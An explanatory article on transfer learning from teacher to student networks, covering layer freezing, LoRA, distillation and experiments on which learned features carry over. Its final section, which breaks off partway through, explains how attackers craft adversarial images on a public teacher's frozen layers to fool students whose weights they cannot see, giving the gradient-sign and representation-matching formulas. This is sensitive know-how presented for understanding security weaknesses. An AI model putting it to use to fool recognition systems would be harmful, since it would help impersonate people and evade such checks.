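# Fine-Tuning a Teacher Network into a Student, and What the Student Inherits

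## How a student network is made from a teacher

Transfer learning applies what a neural network has learned on one task to another. Most commonly, a developer copies a network that someone else has trained, then retrains some or all of the copy on a smaller set of examples for a related task. The original network is the teacher (many papers say pretrained model or base model) and the retrained copy is the student.

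Developers build a student from a teacher mainly to save training time, computation and data. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of InceptionV3, a 48-layer image classifier from Google, which took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors, using about 1.28 million labelled images. The paper's own face-recognition student took several minutes. The saving comes from copying the teacher's weights, which also copies any flaws the teacher acquired. How much of the teacher remains after retraining depends first on which parts the developer allowed to change.

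The idea goes back to 1976, when Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper in Croatian with a mathematical and geometrical model of transfer in training a perceptron, an early, simple neural network. In 1981, Bozinovski reported testing it on images of letters and found that earlier training could hurt the second task as well as help it.

### Layers, weights and representations

VGG-Face, one of the teachers that Wang and colleagues used, identifies which of 2,622 people a photograph of a face shows. Its training set held 2.6 million images. A photograph enters the network as a list of 150,528 numbers, which give the strength of red, green and blue at each point of a 224 by 224 grid. The list then passes through sixteen layers, each of which turns the list it receives into a new one.

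To produce a single number of its output, a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. Every layer but the last then replaces a negative result with zero. For a whole layer *k* this reads

h_k = max(0, W_k h_(k−1) + b_k)

where h_(k−1) is the incoming list, W_k the table of weights and b_k the list of biases. In VGG-Face the first 13 layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Layers 14 and 15 connect every incoming number to every outgoing one, and each puts out 4,096 numbers. Layer 16 turns the last 4,096 into 2,622 scores, one per person, and the highest score is the answer.

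The list of numbers h_k is the photograph's representation at layer *k*. A feature is a property of the input that one of these numbers, or some combination of them, responds to. In the shallow layers, near the input, features are simple, such as lines and edges. The deep layers, near the output, combine them into more complex patterns.

The weights start out random, and training sets them by repeated small corrections. For each labelled photograph the training program converts the scores into probabilities and computes a loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right person. It then works out the gradient: for every weight *w*, how fast the loss *L* would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight takes a small step the other way,

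w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with the learning rate η setting the size of the step. After enough steps over enough photographs the network puts most faces under the right name.

The loss measures only whether the network's answers are right, but training also produces something more general. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, 2026) explains that a network builds an internal description of its input while learning to fit its task. A developer can reuse this description. It contains no information that was missing from the input, but it can make the useful information easier to extract, so that a simple further step is enough to answer a new question.

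### Copying, freezing and retraining

Suppose a developer now wants to recognise 65 other people. Wang and colleagues built this student from PubFig, a collection of photographs of 83 celebrities, after removing the 18 who also appeared in the teacher's training set. For a teacher of *N* layers, the procedure has four steps.

1. Copy the first *N* − 1 layers with their weights. For VGG-Face that is 15 layers. The sixteenth stays behind, since its 2,622 scores belong to the wrong people.
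2. Add a new final layer, the head, with one output for each class in the new task. Here it has 65 outputs, and its weights start at random values.
3. Choose a number *K* and freeze the first *K* layers, so that training leaves their weights exactly as the teacher had them.
4. Train the remaining *N* − *K* layers on the student's own images, with the same gradient steps as before.

The new head is small. It needs 4,096 × 65 weights and 65 biases, 266,305 numbers in all, while the 15 copied layers hold about 134 million. If the developer freezes all 15, training sets about 0.2% of the network, and the student's scores for a photograph *x* are

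S(x) = W_N · T_(N−1)(x) + b_N

where T_(N−1)(x) is the teacher's own representation at its last layer but one. Only W_N and b_N are new. A linear head trained on a frozen representation in this way goes by the name of linear probe, and researchers also use it as a measuring instrument: Zhao and Ting judge a representation in practice by how well a linear probe does on it with few labels. It is cheap for another reason too. Frozen layers always give the same output for the same photograph, so the developer can run each image through them once, store the 4,096 numbers, and train the head on the stored lists alone.

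Wang and colleagues trained a student from the teacher using 650 photographs, ten of each of 65 people, and it named 93.47% of test faces correctly. They then trained the same architecture from random weights on the same task, and its accuracy stayed close to chance, which is about 1.5% for 65 people. Both networks could in principle compute the same functions, but 650 photographs were too few to learn the 134 million weights that turn pixels into a usable description of a face. The student inherited those weights from the teacher, which had learned them from 2.6 million images.

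### Which layers to retrain

The choice of *K* gives three standard ways of making a student. A deep-layer feature extractor freezes all *N* − 1 copied layers and trains only the head. A mid-layer feature extractor freezes fewer layers, and the copied layers above them start from the teacher's weights but can change during training. Full fine-tuning sets *K* to zero, so every layer can change.

Wang and colleagues recommend the deep-layer extractor when the two tasks are very similar or the training budget is small. The mid-layer extractor tends to work better when the tasks are less alike and there is more data. Full fine-tuning suits a task that differs considerably from the teacher's, and it needs even more data. They tried all three on four tasks to pick the most accurate student for each as the target of an attack.

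| Student's task | Teacher | Training images | Deep-layer extractor | Mid-layer extractor (layers frozen) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 65 people | VGG-Face | 5,850 | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| Irises, 1,000 people | VGG16 | 16,000 | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | VGG16 | 39,209 | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| Flowers, 102 types | ResNet50 | 6,149 | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

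VGG16 and ResNet50 are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs of objects and animals. The mid-layer column has a small built-in advantage because Wang and colleagues tried every possible *K* and kept the best.

Freezing layers limits the student to what the teacher's representation offers. Each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, so if the frozen layers have discarded a detail that matters for the new task, no head can recover it. If the detail survives in a tangled form, a linear head may still be unable to use it. Unfreezing removes this limit, but many more weights must then be learned from the same images. With 5,850 face photographs, there are about 46 weights to learn per photograph when only the head is trained, and about 23,000 when the whole network is. Many settings of the full network's 134 million weights will fit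 those photographs, but most of them do badly on new ones.

The first limit hardly matters for faces. VGG-Face had already learned to tell people apart, and features that distinguish 2,622 people distinguish 65 others almost as well, so retraining could improve little and might do a lot of damage. The limit matters much more for traffic signs, because the deep layers of VGG16 serve to sort everyday objects. A new head placed on top of those layers reached only 62.51% accuracy. Keeping the first ten layers and retraining the rest raised accuracy to 96.16%, which fits the finding that shallow layers are general and deep ones more specialised. There were also about 900 images per sign to retrain with. Retraining the first ten layers as well made the student slightly worse.

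The amount of data alone does not determine which method works better. The flower student had about 60 images per class, fewer than the 90 per person in the face data, yet full fine-tuning still beat the frozen extractor by more than 50 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the tasks. But ResNet50 also has a different design and far fewer weights than VGG-Face, which may have made retraining it safer, and the results in the table are not enough to separate the two explanations.

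The rule works poorly for irises. A close-up of an iris looks nothing like an ImageNet photograph, so under the rule the developer should retrain several layers, but the deep-layer extractor scored highest. It beat the mid-layer extractor by only 0.05 percentage points, or two images in a test set of 4,000, so the two are effectively tied. Its larger lead over full fine-tuning may be due to scarce data, since the 16,000 images are spread over 1,000 people, leaving 16 for each.

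A further test on faces shows most clearly how quickly retraining can go wrong. Wang and colleagues cut the data to 50 photographs per person and froze 13 layers instead of 15. Accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 97.69% for the deep-layer extractor on the same reduced data. In the standard 16-layer VGG design, layers 14 and 15 hold nearly 120 million weights, so unfreezing them means retraining almost nine tenths of the network on 3,250 photographs.

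There is some reason to read these low scores with caution. A fully fine-tuned student starts from the same copied weights as a deep-layer extractor, and it could in principle reach the same solution if training left the copied layers unchanged. It ended up 23 points lower on faces because of the number of training images, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Smaller steps or an earlier stop might well have narrowed the gap.

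Many developers in 2018 did not choose a method themselves. Google Cloud ML's tutorial led users to a deep-layer extractor built on InceptionV3, and its sample code had no setting for any other method. PyTorch's tutorial allowed both the deep-layer extractor and full fine-tuning but described the extractor as more accurate. Microsoft's toolkit, CNTK, defaulted to full fine-tuning.

### Low-rank adaptation

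The largest teachers are now language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text, and fine-tuning them differs in two ways. A student language model usually keeps the teacher's final layer, because it still produces text and the list of possible outputs is the same. Full fine-tuning also becomes harder because of the memory it needs. Training stores a gradient for every weight that may change, and the usual methods also store two running averages per weight. For a model with tens of billions of weights, this takes several times the memory needed to run it.

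LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the teacher's weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. Take a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. The developer adds two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is a small number such as 8, and the layer now computes with

W + BA

in place of *W*. Only *A* and *B* change in training. For a layer the size of VGG-Face's fifteenth, 4,096 by 4,096, the frozen matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while *A* and *B* at *r* = 8 have 65,536 between them, one for every 256.

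The product *BA* has as many entries as *W*, but it cannot take on arbitrary values. *A* reduces the layer's input to *r* numbers and *B* maps these to the output, so the correction can change the output in at most *r* independent directions. LoRA therefore falls between freezing a layer, which permits no change to its weights, and full fine-tuning, which permits any change, and it can be applied at every depth of the network at once. Developers normally start *B* at zero, so the student is an exact copy of its teacher before the first training step. After training, they can add *BA* into *W* permanently, or store *A* and *B* as a small separate file, called an adapter, and run many students on a single copy of the teacher.

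Zhao and Ting, writing in August 2026, list three ways of fine-tuning a pretrained model: updating all the weights, training a low-rank correction, or training only a linear output layer. They omit the mid-layer extractor, which did so well on traffic signs. The evidence on how often developers use each method is indirect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorted downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, by how each model was derived from its base. Supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example inputs paired with the right answers, had the largest share at 21%. Continued pretraining, which applies the teacher's own kind of training to new material, followed with 16%. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, had 5% at the second round of derivation, when someone adapts an already adapted model. An adapter trained for private use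 barely registers in download counts, so LoRA probably accounts for a larger share of students than of downloads.

### Distillation

The words "teacher" and "student" are also used in distillation, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In distillation, the developer trains one network to match another's outputs, or sometimes its representations, without copying any weights. To distil VGG-Face, a developer would run photographs through it, record the 2,622 probabilities it gives for each, and train a second network to produce similar probabilities. The second network can be much smaller, have a different design and number of layers, and start from random weights. It learns the teacher's task, whereas a student made by copying weights usually learns a new one.

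A student that copies a teacher's layer inherits everything in that layer's weights, including behaviour that no photograph in the student's data would bring out. Distillation passes on only what appears in the teacher's responses to the inputs the developer chose. Some developers combine the two methods by starting from a teacher's weights and then training on its outputs.

### How many students come from how few teachers

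By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and based on Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that more than 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. According to Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, Hugging Face's August survey counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta near 58,000. The three companies' models therefore had about 292,000 derivatives, roughly a tenth of all public models on the site. Developers were adding between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day, which is consistent with the November figure.

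Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number for the same month. Such figures are hard to interpret, partly because "derivatives" can include merges of several models and quantised copies, as Diario TI notes in *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. Quantised copies hold the teacher's weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. They have not been retrained, so they are hardly students, though they keep nearly everything the teacher had. Qwen is also more than one teacher, since Alibaba has released more than 460 models under the name.

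Many students are also several generations removed from the original network. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each fine-tuned model to its parent, and found sprawling family trees in which one developer's student had become the next developer's teacher.

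## Which learned features carry over: experiments from 2014 to 2020

The rule that shallow layers are general and deep layers specialised owes much to a 2014 experiment. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured, layer by layer, how well features learned for one task serve another. Researchers who trained image networks had often noticed that the first layer learned much the same features whatever the task, namely blobs of colour and Gabor filters (small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle). The last layer is tied to the classes of its own task, so features must stop being general somewhere between the two, but nobody had measured where.

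### Copying the first n layers

Yosinski and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. For every *n* from 1 to 7, they then copied the first *n* layers of A's network, froze them, added layers with random weights on top, and trained those upper layers on B. The benchmark was the network trained entirely on B, which classified 62.5% of test photographs correctly. If a student with *n* layers from A matches that accuracy, the features in those layers are general, at least for B.

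A lower figure is harder to interpret. It could mean that A's features are of little use for B, or that the features are fine but the new upper layers trained badly. To tell these apart, Yosinski and colleagues ran a control in which they copied the first *n* layers of B's own network, froze them, randomised everything above, and trained the upper layers on B again. Here the frozen features are known to suit the task, and a set of upper weights that scores 62.5% must exist because the original network had it. If the rebuilt network scores lower, training has failed to find those weights again.

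The total loss at each *n* then splits in two:

loss from failed retraining = accuracy of B's network − accuracy with B's own layers frozen

loss from specificity = accuracy with B's own layers frozen − accuracy with A's layers frozen

The rebuilt network did as well as the original when one or two of its own layers were frozen. It did worse with three to six frozen, and the drop was largest at four and five. Yosinski and colleagues attributed this to co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers train together and come to rely on each other's peculiarities. When one of them is frozen and the other restarts from random weights, gradient descent does not recover the old arrangement. The drop nearly disappeared at six and seven frozen layers, probably because so little remained to relearn.

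A's first two layers worked almost perfectly for B, which was a new finding for layer 2. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and further from layer 4 on. Most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 also appeared in the control, so co-adaptation explains that part. At layers 6 and 7, the control had recovered but the student with A's layers had not, so the features themselves were too specific to A. By layer 7, the student was about 8 points below the benchmark.

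If a developer freezes the lower half of a network and the student performs poorly, the cause may be that the cut fell between layers that depended on each other, not that the teacher's features were unsuitable. In the control, letting the copied layers train along with the rest removed this drop in performance entirely. The subtraction assumes that cutting A's network hurts performance as much as cutting B's, which is reasonable for two random halves of the same collection. There were also few runs because each network took nine and a half days to train on a graphics processor.

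How well features transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, and random halves of ImageNet are very similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, and a random split puts six or seven in each half, so both teachers learn features for cats. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural things. They sorted most classes automatically and 68 by hand, including pizza (man-made) and volcano (natural). With seven layers frozen, students fell about 25 points below their benchmarks, compared with 8 for the random halves. Frozen layers from the distant task still did better than frozen random layers. With three or more random layers, accuracy was close to chance, though that training failed to converge and other settings might have worked better.

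The same progression from general to specific features appeared in networks trained on a task without images. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, trained small networks to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box, and moved the charge to create related tasks. The first of the four hidden layers was general across charge positions, and deeper layers were progressively more specific. How specific a layer was also depended on the network's width, with the third layer highly specific in narrow networks and quite general in wider ones.

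### A gain that outlasted retraining

Yosinski and colleagues also let the layers copied from A change while the student trained on B. These students scored higher than the network trained on B alone, by 1.6 points on average over all values of *n* and by 2.1 points when they copied at least five layers. This was unexpected because people usually copy a teacher when data is scarce, and B had 645,000 photographs. The advantage also remained after 450,000 further training steps, as many as the teacher's own training took.

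Training for twice as long accounts for a few tenths of a point of the student's gain. A control network that got its own layers back and then retrained in full had the same total number of steps, but the students with A's layers still beat it by 1.4 points on average, and by 1.7 when they kept at least five layers. Yosinski and colleagues attributed this remaining gain to the lingering effect of having seen A's photographs.

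### Training from scratch for longer

Four years later, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, questioned whether copying improved the final result at all. They studied object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it, because nearly everyone at the time built detectors from an ImageNet teacher. They trained versions of a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on the 118,000 training photographs in the COCO collection, starting some from an ImageNet teacher and others from random weights. They scored each version by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough.

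Kaiming He and colleagues changed the normalisation method and the length of training. Most detectors rescaled each layer's numbers using averages over the images in a training batch. Because detectors work on large pictures, only two fitted on each processor, which made the averages unreliable. A student could avoid the problem by keeping the averages from ImageNet, but a network starting from random weights had no such averages. Part of the teacher's apparent advantage therefore came from avoiding a technical fault. He's team switched to normalisation methods without this weakness and trained for longer, up to 540,000 steps.

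| Training steps | ResNet-50, random weights | ResNet-50, copied weights | ResNet-101, random weights | ResNet-101, copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

At 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the network that started with copied weights scored about three and a half points higher than the one that started with random weights. By 540,000 steps this advantage had disappeared. Most earlier comparisons had stopped at the shorter schedule, when the network with random weights was still improving.

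Training from scratch on COCO takes three times as many steps as fine-tuning the student, but the two routes process about the same number of pixels once the teacher's training is included. Kaiming He and colleagues assumed 100 passes over ImageNet for the teacher and 24 over COCO for the student, against 72 over COCO for the network trained from scratch. Over all passes, that comes to roughly 9.5 trillion pixels for teacher and student together and 9.1 trillion for training from scratch.

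Copied weights helped least on tasks that needed exact positions. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that overlapped the true one very closely, networks trained from scratch scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than those that started with copied weights. In locating points on the human body, networks trained from scratch caught up without extra training steps. ImageNet teachers are trained to classify photographs, which involves little training in locating objects.

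The detector trained from random weights matched the one that started from copied weights with as few as 10,000 training photographs, but fell behind with 3,500 or fewer. With 35,000 photographs, both scored 36.3. With 10,000, the copied weights scored 26.0 and the random ones 25.9, although the random start needed 220,000 training steps instead of 60,000. Copied weights led by 16.0 to 9.3 with 3,500 photographs and by 9.9 to 3.5 with 1,000. Tuning the training settings for the random start raised its score with 1,000 photographs only to 5.4. It fitted those photographs as well as the other detector did but performed badly on new ones, so it needed more data rather than longer training.

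Copying also did better than training from scratch on PASCAL VOC, an older collection, by 82.7 to 77.6, even though VOC offered 15,000 training photographs. VOC photographs contain 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO photographs. VOC thus had some 35,000 labelled objects, which lies between the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO photographs, where training from scratch failed, and the 70,000 in 10,000, where it succeeded. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that VOC's smaller numbers of objects and categories explained the result.

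*Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) studied the same pair of detectors and found that they behaved differently even when their accuracy was similar. Finding out what a teacher contributes therefore requires examining the student's internals.

### Medical images and the scale of the weights

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) did this for medical imaging, where teachers trained on ImageNet were standard even though an X-ray looks very different from a photograph of a dog. The main task was to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina. The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it.

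On the full dataset, copying the teacher's weights hardly mattered. ResNet-50 reached 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from the weights of an ImageNet teacher. A plain network with a twentieth as many weights reached 95.8% from either starting point, although it was much worse at ImageNet. On 223,000 chest X-rays, copying helped with some diagnoses and slightly hurt performance on others.

Raghu and colleagues then examined which layers kept the copied features. To compare two layers, they fed both the same images, recorded the outputs, and searched for the combinations of units in one layer that correlated most strongly with combinations in the other. The average correlation is the similarity score. They found that the first layer of a large network stays close to its starting weights even when those weights are random, because the network has far more capacity than the task needs. A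 trained student's similarity to its teacher is therefore weak evidence of reuse by itself. Stronger evidence is that a layer stays more similar to its starting state when it starts from a teacher than when it starts from random weights. This difference was clear only in the lowest two stages (a stage, in ResNet-50, is a block of several layers).

Raghu and colleagues also tested which copied layers speed up training. They copied the teacher's weights up to some depth, randomised the rest, and counted the steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer gave a larger improvement than adding any later block of several layers. Gabor filters generated from a formula worked as well as the copied first layer, so that layer did not have to come from the teacher.

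Some of the benefit came from the scale of the teacher's weights, meaning how large they typically are, rather than from its features. To separate the two, Raghu and colleagues calculated the mean and variance of the teacher's weights in each layer, then drew new random weights with the same mean and variance. This keeps the scale but destroys every feature. Scale matters because a signal passes through dozens of layers, and weights that are slightly too large or too small at each one make it grow or fade. Networks that started with the teacher's scale trained markedly faster than networks with ordinary random weights. With little data they were also more accurate, as these AUC figures for ResNet-50 show.

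| Retinal photographs | Ordinary random weights | Random weights with the teacher's scale | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not reported | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 photographs, scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that copying added, though this result comes from one network on one task.

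Raghu and colleagues argued that even the gain at 5,000 photographs mostly reflects an oversized network. Their smaller networks scored 93.6% from random weights on the same data, better than ResNet-50 from random weights, and copying added only 0.1 to 0.3 points to them. This explanation is fair, but the copied ResNet-50 still had the best result at 5,000 photographs, so a hospital with that much data would have done well to copy.

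The experiments also failed to reproduce the co-adaptation loss. Raghu and colleagues froze the lower layers of an ImageNet network and started the upper layers from either the teacher's weights or random weights. The choice made almost no difference. They suggested that the upper layers had to change so much for medical images that their earlier co-adaptation with the lower layers was of no value. This is compatible with the 2014 result, where the network was relearning its original task and the lost upper layers had been ideal for it. In the same tests, frozen ImageNet layers did much better than frozen random layers on retinal photographs. The teacher's features were therefore useful for the task, even though a network that was free to retrain and had plenty of data could do without them.

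### Shuffled images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang studied why copying a teacher's weights helps a student even on images unlike any the teacher has seen. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and on three collections that show the same 345 kinds of object as photographs, clip art and quick line drawings, with 50,000 training images for each dataset. On all four datasets, the students outperformed networks trained from scratch. On clip art, the students scored 74.3%, compared with 57.9% for the networks trained from scratch.

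To separate visual features from whatever else a teacher provides, "What is being transferred in transfer learning?" (2020) cut every image of the new task into equal blocks and shuffled them at random. Large blocks leave most edges and parts of objects intact. Single-pixel blocks preserve only the image's colours, so feature detectors copied from the teacher have nothing to detect. If visual features were the whole benefit, the student's lead over a network trained from scratch should shrink as the blocks get smaller and finally vanish.

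On photographs and clip art, the students' lead in accuracy over networks trained from scratch shrank when the images were shuffled, so reuse of visual features explains a good part of that lead. On line drawings, the lead did not shrink. Shuffling drastically slowed the training of networks that started from scratch, but students learned at a fairly steady pace whatever the block size, so something in the teacher's weights other than visual features was making training easier. Neyshabur and colleagues attributed this to low-level statistics, meaning the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling does not change. The test does not identify which property of the weights is responsible, but their scale, which *Transfusion* had isolated, is an obvious candidate.

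### Students of one teacher compared

Neyshabur and colleagues next fine-tuned the same teacher twice on the same task and compared the two students using centred kernel alignment. This measures how closely two layers match in which images they represent as similar, with 1 meaning a full match. These are the figures for chest X-rays.

| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
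|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two students | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Student and network from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.08 |
| Two networks from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.04 |

The students resemble the teacher less in deeper layers, as the earlier experiments would predict. They resemble each other more than either resembles the teacher, which means that retraining changed both in similar ways. The absolute values are less reliable. Raghu and colleagues, using their correlation measure and retinal photographs, found a similarity of 0.65 between the first layers of two ResNet-50s trained from different random weights, whereas the value in this table is 0.002. Such scores are useful only for comparisons within one study.

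The students' weights were also close. Each network's full list of weights can be treated as a point in space, and on clip art the straight-line distance between two students was 178, compared with 822 between two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the difference was much smaller, with a distance of 200 between students and 255 between networks trained from scratch.

### The straight path between two students

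Closeness leaves open whether two students have found the same solution or two different ones that happen to lie near each other. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by mixing their weights. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the full lists of weights of two networks, then

Θ_λ = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂

gives a new network for each λ between 0 and 1. A weight that is 0.2 in one student and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3 at the halfway point. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixed network travels in a straight line from one student to the other, and one can measure its error at every step without any further training.

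Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally ruins the result, because the networks may do the same job with different units, and averaging then mixes units that do different jobs. The error rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights, and researchers call this rise a barrier. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights, and training moves downhill. If the loss stays low along the straight line between two trained networks, they lie in the same basin and have linear connectivity.

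There was no barrier between two students of one teacher, but there was a clear one between two networks trained from scratch. Some mixtures of the two students' weights even performed slightly better than either student. The students had started from identical weights and the other two networks had not, so a shared start alone might have explained the difference. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two networks that began from the same random weights. The barriers became slightly smaller but remained large, which suggests that the shared starting point must be trained to keep both runs in one basin.

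The basin is broad. For students trained on photographs, the error averaged 21.1% across it and stayed within half a percentage point of that average. The basin also held students trained on different tasks. When one student had trained on photographs and the other on clip art, the mixture halfway between them did better on clip art than either student did. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning adjusts the student within a region that the teacher's training has already determined. The path test shows that students stay in this region, but not that the region is the best one.

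Teachers appear to enter the basin well before they finish training. On line drawings, students fine-tuned from the teacher's checkpoint at the tenth pass over ImageNet did as well as those from later checkpoints. On photographs and clip art, students kept improving with later checkpoints until about the sixtieth pass. The teacher's accuracy was a poor guide to student performance. It jumped at pass 30, when the learning rate dropped, but students fine-tuned from checkpoints just before and just after the jump performed about equally well.

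### More than one basin in language models

Image classification was a favourable case. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) ran the path test on students of BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the barrier between every pair of 100 students that differed only in the order of the training examples and the random weights of the new head.

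The students fell into two clusters, with low-loss paths within each and barriers between them. The clusters had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences, 84.4% and 83.9%, but differed on sentence pairs written to expose a shortcut. For example, "The nurse called the driver" does not imply "The driver called the nurse", but a network that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The larger cluster classified 30.1% of such pairs correctly on average, and the smaller one, with 12 students, only 9.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so both relied heavily on the shortcut. But the 12 students seem to have treated sentences as unordered collections of words, while the others made some use of sentence structure. Students in the smaller cluster tended to do better on pairs designed to fool a network that relies on structure.

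Longer training did not move a student out of the wrong basin. On a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, students near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, while those deep inside either cluster became more settled there with more training. The two clusters behaved much more alike on that task, differing by about one point on the set of trick questions. On a third task, judging grammar, only one of the 48 students stood apart from the rest, and it happened to be the best at recognising unfamiliar kinds of error.

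Juneja and colleagues concluded that a teacher's students may end up in a few basins rather than just one. The number may depend on how the teacher and the head were trained. Students of RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and relied less on the word-matching shortcut, although barriers of similar size still separated some of them. For BERT, training the head alone before unfreezing the other layers made most of the clustering disappear. While the copied layers are frozen, the loss has only one valley, so every run begins full fine-tuning with nearly the same head.

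### Where the two sides agree

Nobody in this dispute denied that copying weights speeds up training, or that the most widely reusable features are near the input. Kaiming He and colleagues said they needed longer training schedules because their networks had to learn the edges and textures that a teacher would have supplied. Raghu and colleagues found meaningful reuse only in the lowest two stages. Neyshabur and colleagues disturbed the weights of one layer at a time and found that this did more damage the closer the layer was to the output. They too interpreted this as a sign that the lower layers are the general ones.

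Studies still disagree about final accuracy, and much of the disagreement depends on how much data and training the network without a teacher received. On clip art, Neyshabur and colleagues gave it 50,000 images, about 145 per class, and 100 passes, the same as the student. It therefore had 5 million views of small pictures, while the detectors that caught up on COCO had 8.5 million views of pictures about twenty times as large. The 16-point gap on clip art might well have narrowed with longer training. Too little training is a less likely explanation for the gap on chest X-rays, where the network trained from scratch had 400 passes to the student's 200 and still ended 1.0 to 2.6 points behind on each of the five diagnoses. Both networks overfitted the X-rays, and a network that overfits needs more images. *Transfusion* used over four times as many X-rays and found no consistent benefit from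 copying.

These measurements of depth come from convolutional image networks, and the BERT results suggest that not all of the findings apply to transformers. Evidence from 2026 indicates that the random seed used to pretrain the teacher already determines much of what fine-tuning can achieve.

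## Inputs crafted on the teacher that fool the student

A student keeps much of its teacher's representation, especially in the layers that the student's developer froze. Many teachers are public, so anyone can download one and study the layers that its students depend on. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used this access to attack students whose weights and training data they could not see.

### Adversarial examples

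An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misjudges it. In a photograph, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Attackers often find it with the same gradients that training uses. Training keeps the photograph fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

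x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, such as a chosen person's name, so it is harder than a non-targeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer.

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which companies seldom publish for a working system. Without them, an attacker usually has to send the system many trial images and learn from its outputs, and such attacks tend to succeed less often. But if the system is a student built on a public teacher, the attacker can download any weights that fine-tuning left unchanged. In the face-recognition student with 15 frozen layers, only about 0.2% of the weights were trained, and an attacker can get the rest by downloading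 VGG-Face.

### Matching a representation

Suppose a student copies its teacher's first *K* layers and freezes them. The student's scores for an image *x* are then

S(x) = g(T_K(x))

where T_K(x) is the teacher's representation at layer *K* and *g* stands for all the layers above, which the attacker does not know. Now take a target image x_t, say a photograph of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. If the attacker can alter a different photograph into an image x′ with the same representation as the target, then

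S(x′) = g(T_K(x′)) = g(T_K(x_t)) = S(x_t)

The student gives both images the same scores whatever *g* is. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if the two images match at layer *K*, they match at every layer above it. Further training of the upper layers does not change this.

A perfect match is rarely possible with a faint change, so the attacker looks for the closest match available. Starting from a source photograph x_s, Wang and colleagues solved this problem:

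minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

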